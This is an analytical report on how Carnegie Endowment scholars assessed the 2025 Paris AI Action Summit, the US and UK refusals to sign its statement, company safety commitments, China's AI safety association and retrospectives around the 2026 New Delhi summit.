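# Carnegie Endowment scholars on the Paris AI Action Summit and the US and UK refusals to sign its statement

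## The Paris summit, its statement and the two refusals

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. At its close, about sixty governments and regional bodies signed the non-binding "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris Statement). The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it, though they had signed the declarations of both earlier summits in the series. Both later endorsed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Commentators still disagree about what the refusals in Paris meant.

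Several of those commentators are scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that Andrew Carnegie founded in 1910. It has its headquarters in Washington and research centres in Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The Endowment takes no institutional positions, so the articles it publishes express only their authors' views.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government began the summit series at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to Laura Caroli's *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The summit dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and the dangers it might bring, from help with cyberattacks and biological weapons to a loss of human control. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed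 the Bletchley Declaration, a count that a British minister confirmed in HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance*. Both the United States and China signed. According to a later ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the signatories acknowledged the need for action on these risks and agreed to work on them together. The summit also set up the panel of experts that later wrote the International AI Safety Report.

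In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a declaration in Seoul on "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. The more concrete result was a set of voluntary safety commitments from sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit, defining the level of severe risk it considered intolerable and explaining how it would test its models against that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Caroli reports that many of the companies had published their frameworks by February 2025.

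### From "safety" to "action"

France hosted the next full summit and renamed it, replacing "safety" with "action". Caroli interprets "action" as meaning AI adoption. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism, and he devoted the programme to innovation and investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. He also wanted a large attendance, and more than 1,000 participants came from over 100 countries. This helped France attract investors but made it much harder to agree on a common text.

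The largest announcements were about money. Macron presented €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then announced €200 billion for Europe as a whole. A group of more than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of that, and the Commission added the other €50 billion.

Accounts differ on how much room the summit left for safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, is scathing in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. He describes security presentations that participants hastily arranged in hotels around Paris, and a discussion of the International AI Safety Report in a back room. Caroli is milder. She agrees that safety almost vanished from the official documents and the leaders' speeches, but she found that people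 were still actively discussing it at the hundred or so side events. She also notes that China announced CnAISDA, an association that serves as its answer to the Western AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test advanced models.

### What the signatories agreed

The Paris Statement runs to six numbered paragraphs. The French presidency issued the French version as the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), with a note that it is a translation from English. In it the signatories affirm six priorities:

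- making AI more accessible, so as to narrow the digital divide between and within countries;
- ensuring that AI is open to all, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- creating good conditions for innovation while avoiding the concentration of the market in a few hands;
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
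- strengthening international cooperation and the coordination of AI governance.

Three measures accompany the list, and none required much of the governments that signed. Nine founding countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Chile, launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support shared data, computing power, audits and training. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and recognised a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

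The signatories acknowledge resolutions of the UN General Assembly and the work of UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the G7 and others, and they reaffirm a commitment to start two UN projects, a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. They also call for worldwide reflection on many subjects, including safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. The French wording is slightly more deferential to international frameworks than the English. In French the signatories want safe and inclusive AI "dans le respect des cadres internationaux" (in compliance with international frameworks), whereas in English they only take those frameworks "into account".

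The statement has one short paragraph on safety in the Bletchley sense. In it, the signatories praise the earlier summits and "note" the voluntary commitments from them. The only risk they commit to keep addressing is to the integrity of information. The dangers that concerned delegates at Bletchley, such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of control, do not appear. A footnote restricts the whole text to civil uses of AI, as at the previous summits.

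### How many signed

Published counts of the statement's signatories range from 57 to 61. The French list has 60 entries: 58 states (including the Vatican), the European Union and the African Union Commission. Patricia Figueiredo and Frank Hersey of the news service MLex gave the same breakdown on the evening of 11 February, in *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (2025). This report therefore uses the figure of 60.

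Most of the other numbers are easy to explain. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reached 60 "countries" by counting the two regional bodies along with the 58 states. The Law Gazette reported 60 national governments plus the two bodies, so it seems to have counted the bodies twice. The figure of 57 comes from the English release, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which numbers its states up to 58 but lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. That release also names thirteen other institutions as signatories, from the United Nations to the AI company Hugging Face, that the French list omits.

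The figure of 61 is harder to explain. Caroli counts 61 "countries and regional blocs", Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives 61 countries, and Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61 countries plus the two regional bodies. Neither official list supports any of these counts. Late signatures may explain the confusion, since the Élysée told the Reuters reporters Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill that more countries could join in the hours after the event. Or someone may have stopped counting at the European Commission, which is entry 61 on the English list.

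Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, like the US and UK, signed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the Paris list. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that several countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign the Paris statement, though a missing name alone does not establish a refusal. China signed both texts.

### The American refusal

Vice President JD Vance spoke to the summit on 11 February, in what Reuters called his first major international speech since taking office. He told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The law firm Mintz summarised his four priorities in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) as keeping American AI the world's gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping AI free of ideological bias, and ensuring that growth from AI benefits workers. Vance warned that too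 much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and its General Data Protection Regulation. He also cautioned other countries against AI deals with authoritarian regimes, a remark most listeners took to be about China.

Vance set out a policy on AI in this speech but gave no reason for not signing the Paris Statement, though many accounts treat the speech as the explanation for the American refusal. Pineau and her colleagues reported that the United States did not immediately explain its decision, and the Law Gazette reported that the US declined to give its reasons. A general dislike of regulation would not fully explain the refusal, because the signatories did not agree to regulate anything.

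For specific objections, the only source is press reporting. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a *Times* report from the first day of the summit that Washington had stipulated that the text must not mention existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), the environmental impact of AI, or the United Nations. *The Paris Summit*, a commentary from the European Policy Centre in Brussels, lists the same three items, but it may well rest on the same report and so adds little confirmation.

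If the *Times* was right about the demands, the United States got its way on one of the three, since the Statement does not mention existential risk. Environmental sustainability appears in the title and among the six priorities, and motivates the energy observatory. The Statement also mentions the United Nations repeatedly. The United States may not have had to push for the omission of existential risk, since Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the draft that leaked on the first morning as making only the most cursory allusion to the aims of Bletchley.

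Other reports put more weight on the statement's wording. Caroli writes that the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This language should not have been a surprise, since the Council of the European Union (2025) had sent its delegations the text on 7 February with "inclusive and sustainable" already in the title. The Seoul declaration, which the United States had signed nine months earlier under President Joe Biden, also had "inclusive" in its title. Between the two summits, Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and began removing diversity programmes from the federal government. An objection to the language is therefore plausible, but no American official confirmed it at the time.

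### The British refusal

The British government did give reasons for not signing, and repeated them in almost the same words for months. A spokesperson told the BBC that it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street told the Press Association more bluntly that the declaration did not reflect British policy on opportunity and security, in a report LBC published as *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

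Both complaints fit the document fairly well. The signatories mostly list existing governance forums and promise to avoid duplication among them. They say almost nothing about security, so the British government, which had created the Bletchley summit, had grounds for disappointment. The restriction to civil uses does not answer the second complaint, because delegates at Bletchley discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons under the same restriction. Days after Paris, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is at least consistent with the emphasis on security in its explanation for not signing.

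Still, these are reasons for finding a text weak, and governments often sign weak texts. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the British government actually disagreed with. Another possible explanation was that Britain was following the United States. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, John Tasioulas and colleagues at the University of Oxford attributed the refusal to strategic alignment with the United States and an older British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Critch and Luke of Queen Mary University of London, in *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, also described a decision to follow the United States. Jeni Tennison, a campaigner on data governance, asked in Computer Weekly whether Britain was trying to stay on Trump's good side. UKAI, a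 trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with "our US partners".

"This isn't about the US," a Downing Street spokesman said of Britain's refusal, which he attributed to the national interest. This denial went too far to be entirely believable. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* recounts that the American objections were already public on Monday 10 February, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Politico that Britain was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force". Yet on Tuesday the prime minister's spokesperson told journalists that the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". Britain also had a motive for caution, because Trump had just decided on tariffs on steel and aluminium. The BBC understood that the government would not immediately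 retaliate.

The critics tended to pass over a good argument that Britain was not simply following Washington. Britain signed other agreements at the same summit. In a written answer of 7 March, published on the website Parallel Parliament under *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark said these covered sustainability, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on the workforce. A government that wanted only to please Washington would hardly have signed a text on sustainability, since the Americans reportedly objected to that subject. Clark also said that Britain had worked hard to agree a text but had failed to reach agreement "on all parts of the declaration", which suggests a real dispute over wording. Alignment with Washington may have made it easier to walk away from that dispute, but this does not show that the dispute was a pretext, and Tasioulas and his colleagues themselves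 name two motives.

Knowing what wording British negotiators wanted changed would settle the matter. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked for that wording in the House of Lords on 29 April. The science minister, Lord Vallance, replied that he was "very happy to write" to her with the details, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. Another peer, Lord Effingham, raised the refusal again in July, and Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, answered him in a letter of 24 July. Twycross (2025) repeated the two reasons from February nearly word for word and did not identify any passage of the Statement to which the government had objected.

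## What Carnegie scholars hoped for from Paris and what they found missing

Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment wrote about the Paris summit in the months before it and again from May 2025. A search found no publications or press comments by them from February or March 2025 about the American and British refusals to sign. The closest is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a theoretical paper published on 11 March by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), including Carnegie's Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan.

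Before the summit, Carnegie's scholars wanted different things from it. Hadrien Pouget hoped France would offer other countries a more attractive way to think about AI than as a danger. Raluca Csernatoni wanted binding rules and doubted that Paris would bring them any closer. Singer focused more on the companies and hoped Chinese and American developers would make the same safety promises.

### Pouget's case for openness

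Pouget, who was an associate fellow at Carnegie, published *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* in July 2024. He began with the focus on frontier risks that Britain, with strong American support, had established at Bletchley. France signed the Bletchley Declaration but continued to play down those risks. It had also nearly caused the EU's AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI, to fail by trying to weaken the restrictions on powerful systems. As the next host, France had moved frontier risks down the agenda in favour of openness and innovation. Pouget thought it did so at least partly to oppose American and British "securitization", or treating AI as a security problem.

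He found the reasons for this in a report by a French government-appointed AI commission, led by the same person who was organising the summit. The commission largely dismissed frontier risks as hype. It suspected that governments were using them to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI development to the companies that already dominated it, most of them American. One of its examples was a US executive order that required American providers of computing power to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The commission saw this as an attempt to slow foreign AI, help economic espionage and reinforce American domination. Pouget observed that the commission was apparently unimpressed that the US had also imposed reporting requirements on its own AI companies.

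Pouget believed France could win support for its position. Many governments worry most about missing out on AI, so he expected openness and innovation to inspire them more than warnings about the future. France had a credible company in Mistral, a start-up recently valued at $2 billion that releases many of its models for others to use and adapt. China and India found France a more reliable and less judgmental partner than Washington or Brussels. Like most of the countries it wanted to persuade, France could not take the strength of its own AI industry for granted.

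However, Pouget did not think that France had worked out what it was offering. It still had to convince other countries that it was not simply protecting its own companies, and to explain why those countries should resist security rules that they might otherwise accept in exchange for access to the technology. Above all, it needed a position on risk. He warned that backing away from earlier agreements was "more likely to antagonize allies and sow confusion" than to make the French vision credible. He suggested that France emphasise risks that more countries cared about, such as the concentration of power, disruption to jobs and the disappearance of languages and cultures. It would then have to show that open development would address these risks better than security controls.

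The Paris Statement covered much of this agenda, including openness, market concentration, jobs and linguistic diversity, and China and India both signed it. According to ORF America's *Paris AI Action Summit*, a new partnership called Current AI began with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years to widen access to open-source data, software and tools. The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From The AI Action Summit* announced a new AI bloc of Europe and much of the rest of the world, built around open source. "Bloc" is too strong a word for the signatories of a non-binding text that required little of them, but Pouget was right that the message would attract a large group of countries.

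Pouget's warning about allies also came true, though not quite for the reasons he expected. He had assumed the United States would still be leading the push on frontier risk. By February 2025 the Trump administration was playing down frontier risks just as France was, yet it refused to sign. The warning fits Britain better, because the British complaint about national security is close to what Pouget would have expected from a country attached to the Bletchley agenda.

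France never gave the answer on risk that Pouget had asked for. The signatories named several of the problems on his list but did not explain how open development would solve them. Macron also did little to dispel the suspicion that France was mainly helping its own industry, since his largest announcement was about private investment in French AI.

### The case for keeping the focus on advanced AI

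Csernatoni, a fellow at Carnegie Europe, saw the same change of agenda coming and disliked it. In *The AI Governance Arms Race* (October 2024), she complained of "AI summit pageantry", in which leaders meet with great publicity and produce little beyond symbolic declarations and voluntary commitments. She thought this was true even of Bletchley and Seoul. Stronger regulation looked even less likely in Paris, because France had played down safety in favour of economic growth.

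She proposed that the summits bring the right people together to push for binding treaties on fast-moving, high-risk technologies. The United Nations would deal with unequal access to AI, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, would continue its work on AI and human rights. The Council had already produced the first legally binding treaty on AI, although Csernatoni noted that it lacked a strong enforcement mechanism.

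Her forecast about safety was correct, but her remedy looks harder to achieve after Paris than before it. She judged the summits by whether they produced a binding agreement to pause high-risk development, and neither Bletchley nor Seoul had come close. If the United States would not sign a weak declaration, it was unlikely to accept a treaty with real obligations. Csernatoni had also warned that American politics could change direction sharply after the 2024 election and undermine the Council of Europe's treaty. The British refusal gives her somewhat more support. Britain said the Paris text lacked practical clarity, so it might have been more willing to sign a more concrete one.

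Singer and Sheehan co-authored a more modest plan, published a week before the summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommended that the series keep its core focus on the governance of advanced AI, because no other forum specialised in the most capable systems. It proposed splitting each summit into two tracks, one for countries with significant AI capabilities and the leading companies to work on safety and governance, and one for a wider group of countries to discuss uses of AI in the public interest. The memo also recommended that any political declaration from governments concentrate on the first track. It has thirty authors and notes that they do not all agree with every recommendation, so it is only a rough guide to what the two Carnegie scholars thought.

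France did almost the reverse, putting its political effort into a single declaration that mostly concerned subjects from the wider track. The memo had warned that such a broad programme could draw the summits into other disputes, such as the regulation of social media. Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act in his speech, though he might well have done so whatever the agenda. A more practical advantage of the two-track plan is that governments could have signed a text on frontier risks without endorsing everything else. That might have suited Britain, but there is little reason to think it would have persuaded the United States to sign.

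### Singer's proposal to the companies

Singer's own Carnegie article, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, came out on 28 January 2025, about two weeks before the summit. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek had just released one of the world's best open-source models, and Singer thought that Chinese models could soon be powerful enough to cause harm worldwide. The US and Chinese governments had agreed on almost nothing about frontier AI, except that a human should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Singer therefore proposed that more Chinese firms sign the Seoul commitments in Paris and publish safety frameworks alongside their Western counterparts. These promises would serve as "temporary scaffolding" until governments built something permanent.

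Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed the Seoul commitments, although the organisers had approached others. But in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments in China. Singer found that the two documents overlapped a good deal, sometimes word for word. In both, the companies promised to have testers attack their models in search of severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about what the models could and could not do, and to set up internal structures for security. He concluded that the Chinese text drew directly on the Seoul one.

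He also saw it as part of a familiar pattern in which China often launches a domestic version of an international idea shortly before joining the international effort. For instance, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. The new commitments also mattered because of who backed them. An industry alliance guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology led the effort, and an earlier pledge from the same alliance had prepared the way for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

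The Seoul commitments centre on red lines, the levels of risk that each company declares intolerable. The Chinese commitments contain more on data security, critical infrastructure and open-source models, but do not focus on red lines. Singer suggested that red lines might have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI. This difference weakens his case for convergence more than he allowed, because red lines are the part of the Seoul commitments that could force a company to hold back a model, rather than just test it and describe its limits.

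Singer got a small part of what he wanted. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) reported that they were Nvidia, Magic AI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. That brought the number of Chinese signatories to three, and Singer's count was the same when he wrote about the commitments again in June. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent had signed only China's domestic version. Singer described no wider agreement between American and Chinese companies.

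### What China launched in Paris

Singer's June paper, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest 2025), dealt mainly with the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). He wrote it with two researchers from outside Carnegie, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. They traced the association to a small group of well-connected experts, including Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. When Britain and the United States founded safety institutes in late 2023, these experts began to want a Chinese equivalent that could communicate with them.

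China's AI safety institute took more than a year to form. During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and some put up websites claiming it. They ended up forming a coalition, so the government did not have to pick a winner. Its members include Tsinghua University, where the association has its address, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research bodies under the industry ministry. One of those bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggested that it might be there to provide administrative support, or to represent industrial development in a group largely concerned with safety.

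The founders presented the association at an official side event of the Paris summit. Singer and colleagues took the choice of venue as a sign that its main purpose is to represent China abroad. The name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The website appeared to exist only in English.

The association can give foreign institutes a single point of contact, advise the Chinese government and raise its experts' prestige. In June 2025 it did not seem to have staff, research teams or a budget, whereas the British institute began with about £50 million a year and had over 100 employees. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models. Some of its members run their own tests, including on whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests is not always clear. Fu wrote that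 the association had government support, though Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government supported it.

Even so, the document that the association handed out in Paris contained more about catastrophic risk than the Paris Statement. It called for scientific agreement on risks and red lines, and for early warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Statement omitted these subjects, which had been the subjects of Bletchley. France and India, the summit's co-chairs, had announced safety institutes in January without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. The Statement is therefore an incomplete record of what happened in Paris. China signed it and still supported work on the dangers it omitted, while Britain refused to sign it but continued to maintain the list of Seoul signatories.

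Singer and colleagues saw the association as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between rival countries without a treaty, as long as each country adapts them to its own interests. Blomquist and colleagues had similarly argued in March that a powerful state pursuing its own advantage may also help make AI safe for everyone, although uncoordinated action may also worsen the race between states. China's experience only partly supports the optimistic view. China adopted the idea of a safety institute and much of the wording of the Seoul commitments, but it had not yet adopted the most demanding parts, which were testing by a national institute and firm limits on what companies may release.

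Singer and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They thought Beijing backed the association largely because it wanted a place in international discussions, and that economic growth remained its priority. They were somewhat encouraged by a Politburo study session in April 2025, whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for monitoring and emergency response systems. But they could not show that the association had influenced the session.

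Singer and colleagues were more pessimistic about cooperation with the United States. Vance had said in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the founding director of the American institute had resigned soon after Trump took office. One of the association's main members, the Beijing Academy, was on a US trade blacklist. The Commerce Department renamed the American institute in June 2025 but kept many of its core functions, which they considered a reason for cautious optimism. They thought Britain and Singapore, which had already approached Chinese organisations, were more likely partners.

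### Csernatoni on Europe after Vance's speech

Csernatoni (2025) wrote about the summit again in May, in *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper on European policy. Like Singer and his colleagues, she discussed Vance's speech but not the refusal to sign. She described a European Union "in a state of disbelief" at his warning to ease its regulation of technology, which came on top of American tariffs and a friendlier policy towards Russia. She was also uneasy about the large investments that Macron and von der Leyen announced in Paris, which in her view showed them joining an AI arms race and putting rapid growth ahead of regulatory caution.

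Serious evidence supports the argument she was answering. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that Europe was falling behind, and largely blamed inconsistent and restrictive regulation. Only 11 percent of EU companies used AI, against a target of 75 percent by 2030. Since 2017, 73 percent of foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products, had come from the United States and 15 percent from China. In 2023 the EU attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, compared with $68 billion in the United States. If strict rules are part of the reason, loosening them could help Europe catch up.

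Csernatoni replied that other obstacles matter more. Europe has a fragmented digital market, too few investors willing to take risks and a heavy dependence on American cloud companies, three of which hold nearly 70 percent of the European market. She argued that deregulation would solve none of these problems and would do political damage. Her main example was the European Commission's decision to withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for people to prove that an AI system had harmed them. The European Parliament had debated and supported the proposal, so dropping it weakened democratic oversight as well as the protection of victims. It also put at risk the "Brussels effect", the tendency of other countries and foreign companies to adopt EU rules, because the EU will have more trouble persuading others to follow rules that it abandons under pressure.

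She argued convincingly that regulation is not Europe's only problem, but less convincingly that it is a minor one. She conceded that Europe's reputation for strict rules, deserved or not, puts off founders and investors. She also attributed American dominance to state-backed investment rather than looser rules, but her main example of current American investment was Stargate, a private venture with $500 billion committed.

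It is also hard to tell how much of the change was due to American pressure. Csernatoni wrote that EU officials were eager to show the United States and technology companies that Europe was a good place to innovate, but she did not show that Vance's speech changed any decision. By her own account, large technology companies and several EU governments, including France's, had already pushed for looser rules while the AI Act was being negotiated. She also described a danger to the Brussels effect, but in May 2025 she could not yet point to a country that had turned away from European rules because of what the Commission had done.

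## What Carnegie scholars said of Paris a year later

The New Delhi summit of February 2026 prompted several people at Carnegie to look back on Paris. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then the Endowment's president, defended the turn from safety to economic opportunity. Scholars at Carnegie India went further and argued that development is as good a basis for international cooperation on AI as safety. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar, had a low opinion of Paris and thought the summits would never govern AI.

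Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who led the Endowment from 2021 to 2026, had attended all four summits. Nidhi Singh, an associate fellow at Carnegie India, interviewed him in April for the podcast episode *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026). Carnegie India used AI to produce the transcript and warns that it may contain errors.

### Why the agenda changed

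Singh asked whether Paris had diluted the safety agenda or made a necessary correction. Cuéllar chose to "split the difference" and called the new direction "predictable and reasonable". He said Bletchley had made AI a subject for world leaders and Seoul had brought in the companies, so he was not surprised that Paris turned to how people could use the technology in health care, education and banking.

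He also thought the French wanted to talk about a future in which European companies were closer to the frontier, because the EU's data rules had given the world the impression that Europeans "viewed their role primarily as regulators". GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025) likewise linked the summit's new name to European leaders' second thoughts about their early AI laws. But its interviewee, Justin Vaïsse of the Paris Peace Forum, insisted that "we certainly have a right to regulate".

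France's wish for a better reputation made the turn predictable, and Pouget predicted it in July 2024. But that wish does not justify the turn, because it gave other countries no reason to spend less time on risks.

Cuéllar made a better argument when Singh asked about Delhi, where people discussed crop yields more than existential risk. He said that people in different places stand to gain different things from a technology, and that without attention to those gains "you cannot really have a global conversation about risks and governance". He compared AI with fossil fuels, which brought cheap fertiliser and let people travel beyond the village where they were born. People who were already well off might have seen little in them except a business opportunity. Similarly, billions of people who will never have access to enough human doctors have more to gain from an imperfect AI system than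 people with good medical care.

The comparison is persuasive about who benefits, but it also suggests a danger in leaving the risks until later. Countries built their economies on fossil fuels long before they negotiated limits on carbon emissions, and by then their dependence made the limits very hard to agree on. Large developing countries also did not always need a benefits-first agenda to attend. India and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, although Britain invited too few countries for this to show much about the rest.

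Cuéllar mentioned ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that launched at the Paris summit, as an example of safety and benefit going together. According to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025), Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord started the initiative, which had raised more than $27 million for free, open-source child-safety tools. Cuéllar liked the idea that smaller companies could use such tools to offer safer services and grow. ROOST has since introduced Osprey, which helps staff investigate harmful content, and announced Coop, a moderation system that can report child sexual abuse material. This work is valuable, but it doesn't address the kind of safety Bletchley was concerned with, such as helping governments find out whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

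### How Cuéllar judged the series after the refusals

Singh also asked how a series built on consensus could continue after the American and British refusals, with the United States more interested in competition than cooperation. Cuéllar replied that it depended on being honest about what the summits had and had not achieved, and said any verdict needed a point of comparison.

He named three things that governments had not achieved:

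- a framework for using AI in defence without a race to automate warfare and a loss of human control over it;
- agreement on the few most beneficial uses of AI, with one place to coordinate money and technical help for them;
- certainty that every frontier model undergoes testing before release if it could materially help non-state groups design cyber, chemical or biological attacks.

On the other side he counted four achievements:

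- a network of AI safety and security institutes, including the American one, which survived the change of administration;
- a UN scientific panel on AI;
- plans at the leading companies for managing the risks of their models;
- laws in New York and California that require some transparency about frontier models.

Cuéllar did not say why the two governments had refused to sign or whether they were right. But his answer suggests he thought the refusals did limited damage, since he praised the British and American institutes as first-rate. Later, when Singh asked whether the real work happens in summit declarations or side conversations, Cuéllar chose side conversations.

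His colleague Tejas Bharadwaj did offer an explanation for the refusals two weeks later, in the Carnegie India essay collection *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). He repeated Britain's stated reasons and inferred the American position from Vance's speech about opportunity. But France had already shifted the summit's focus toward opportunity, so this does not explain why the United States rejected the statement.

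The Paris summit contributed little to most of the achievements on Cuéllar's list. Governments began founding the institutes around the time of Bletchley, companies promised their plans in Seoul, and the two states passed their own laws. The Paris signatories only reaffirmed an existing commitment to the UN panel.

The list is also generous to the companies. Earlier in the interview, Cuéllar had said that some of their commitments were too general about what they would test, how far they would involve outsiders and what they would publish. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that several companies that signed the Seoul commitments have still not published the safety frameworks they promised.

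In January 2026 Cuéllar became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the board of Anthropic, one of these companies. Singh did not mention the role when she introduced him. Anthropic (2026) said new trustees have no financial stake in the company. He later left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, the company announced.

Cuéllar said he would rather live in a world with the summits than without them, in reply to critics who regard them as photo opportunities. He pointed to the eradication of smallpox, the fall in nuclear weapons from 70,000 to about 12,000, and the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. All of these took many meetings that seemed to accomplish little. However, the Montreal Protocol and the main nuclear arms treaties legally bound the countries that joined, and no AI summit has done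 so.

Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) credits each summit with some progress but finds that non-binding efforts "shrink in the face of accelerating technology". As Cuéllar said, the verdict on the summits depends on the standard. They look better than having no summits, but inadequate given the speed of AI, which he said worried him more than the slowness of governments.

### Development as a basis for cooperation

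Cuéllar saw talking about benefits partly as a way to bring more countries into a conversation about risks. Singh and colleagues thought development didn't need that justification. They wrote that the Delhi summit had established development outcomes as "legitimate organizing principles for global AI cooperation", rather than secondary concerns to take up after safety.

They argue from the position of countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere. These countries need to know whether AI will reach poor people, whether it will work in their languages and who controls the computing power. Singh feared that rules made without these countries could keep technological capability concentrated where it already is.

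The Delhi summit produced the Global AI Impact Commons, an example of cooperation on development. This database covers AI projects that have already produced measurable benefits and lists the money, staff and technology each one needed. One entry is Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in Africa, where some countries share India's common-law tradition. Carnegie India contributed to the database and advised the working group behind it, so its scholars were partly assessing their own work. But they warned that the database could become unreliable without steady funding, and suggested adding projects that had failed.

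Development is a legitimate subject for cooperation, but it is less clear whether it should be the main subject of these summits. In a memo they co-authored before Paris, Singer and Sheehan had argued that no other forum specialised in the most capable AI systems. Singh did not answer that point in her essay. She relied more on the large number of governments that endorsed the Delhi Declaration, which shows that the subject is popular but not that governments will pay for it or accept obligations.

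Voluntary promises about development can be as weak as those about safety. India signed voluntary principles on resource-efficient AI at the summit. In another essay in the collection, Adarsh Ranjan pointed out that developers can still build a data centre in India without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment, even though estimates suggest that the centres' water use will more than double between 2025 and 2030.

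### Ravindran's defence of the Delhi summit

Singh also rejected the criticism that India had left safety behind. In June 2026 she raised this criticism with Balaraman Ravindran in another podcast episode, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). Ravindran is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, not a Carnegie scholar, and had chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, so he was defending a process he had helped to run.

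Ravindran estimated that more than 60 percent of the summit's events concerned "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Carnegie India's written summary of the episode omits "access" and adds "trust", which makes the figure sound more like a measure of safety. Even as Ravindran worded it, the figure covers too many subjects to show how much time people spent on safety, let alone on frontier risks.

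He was more convincing about how to begin the conversation. In poorer countries AI could improve basic health care, education and government services, and he thought it would be a mistake to open with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". He gave no source for that figure, which is one chance in a million. Few people would want to build a summit around a risk that small, but those who want more attention to existential risk generally think it is much larger.

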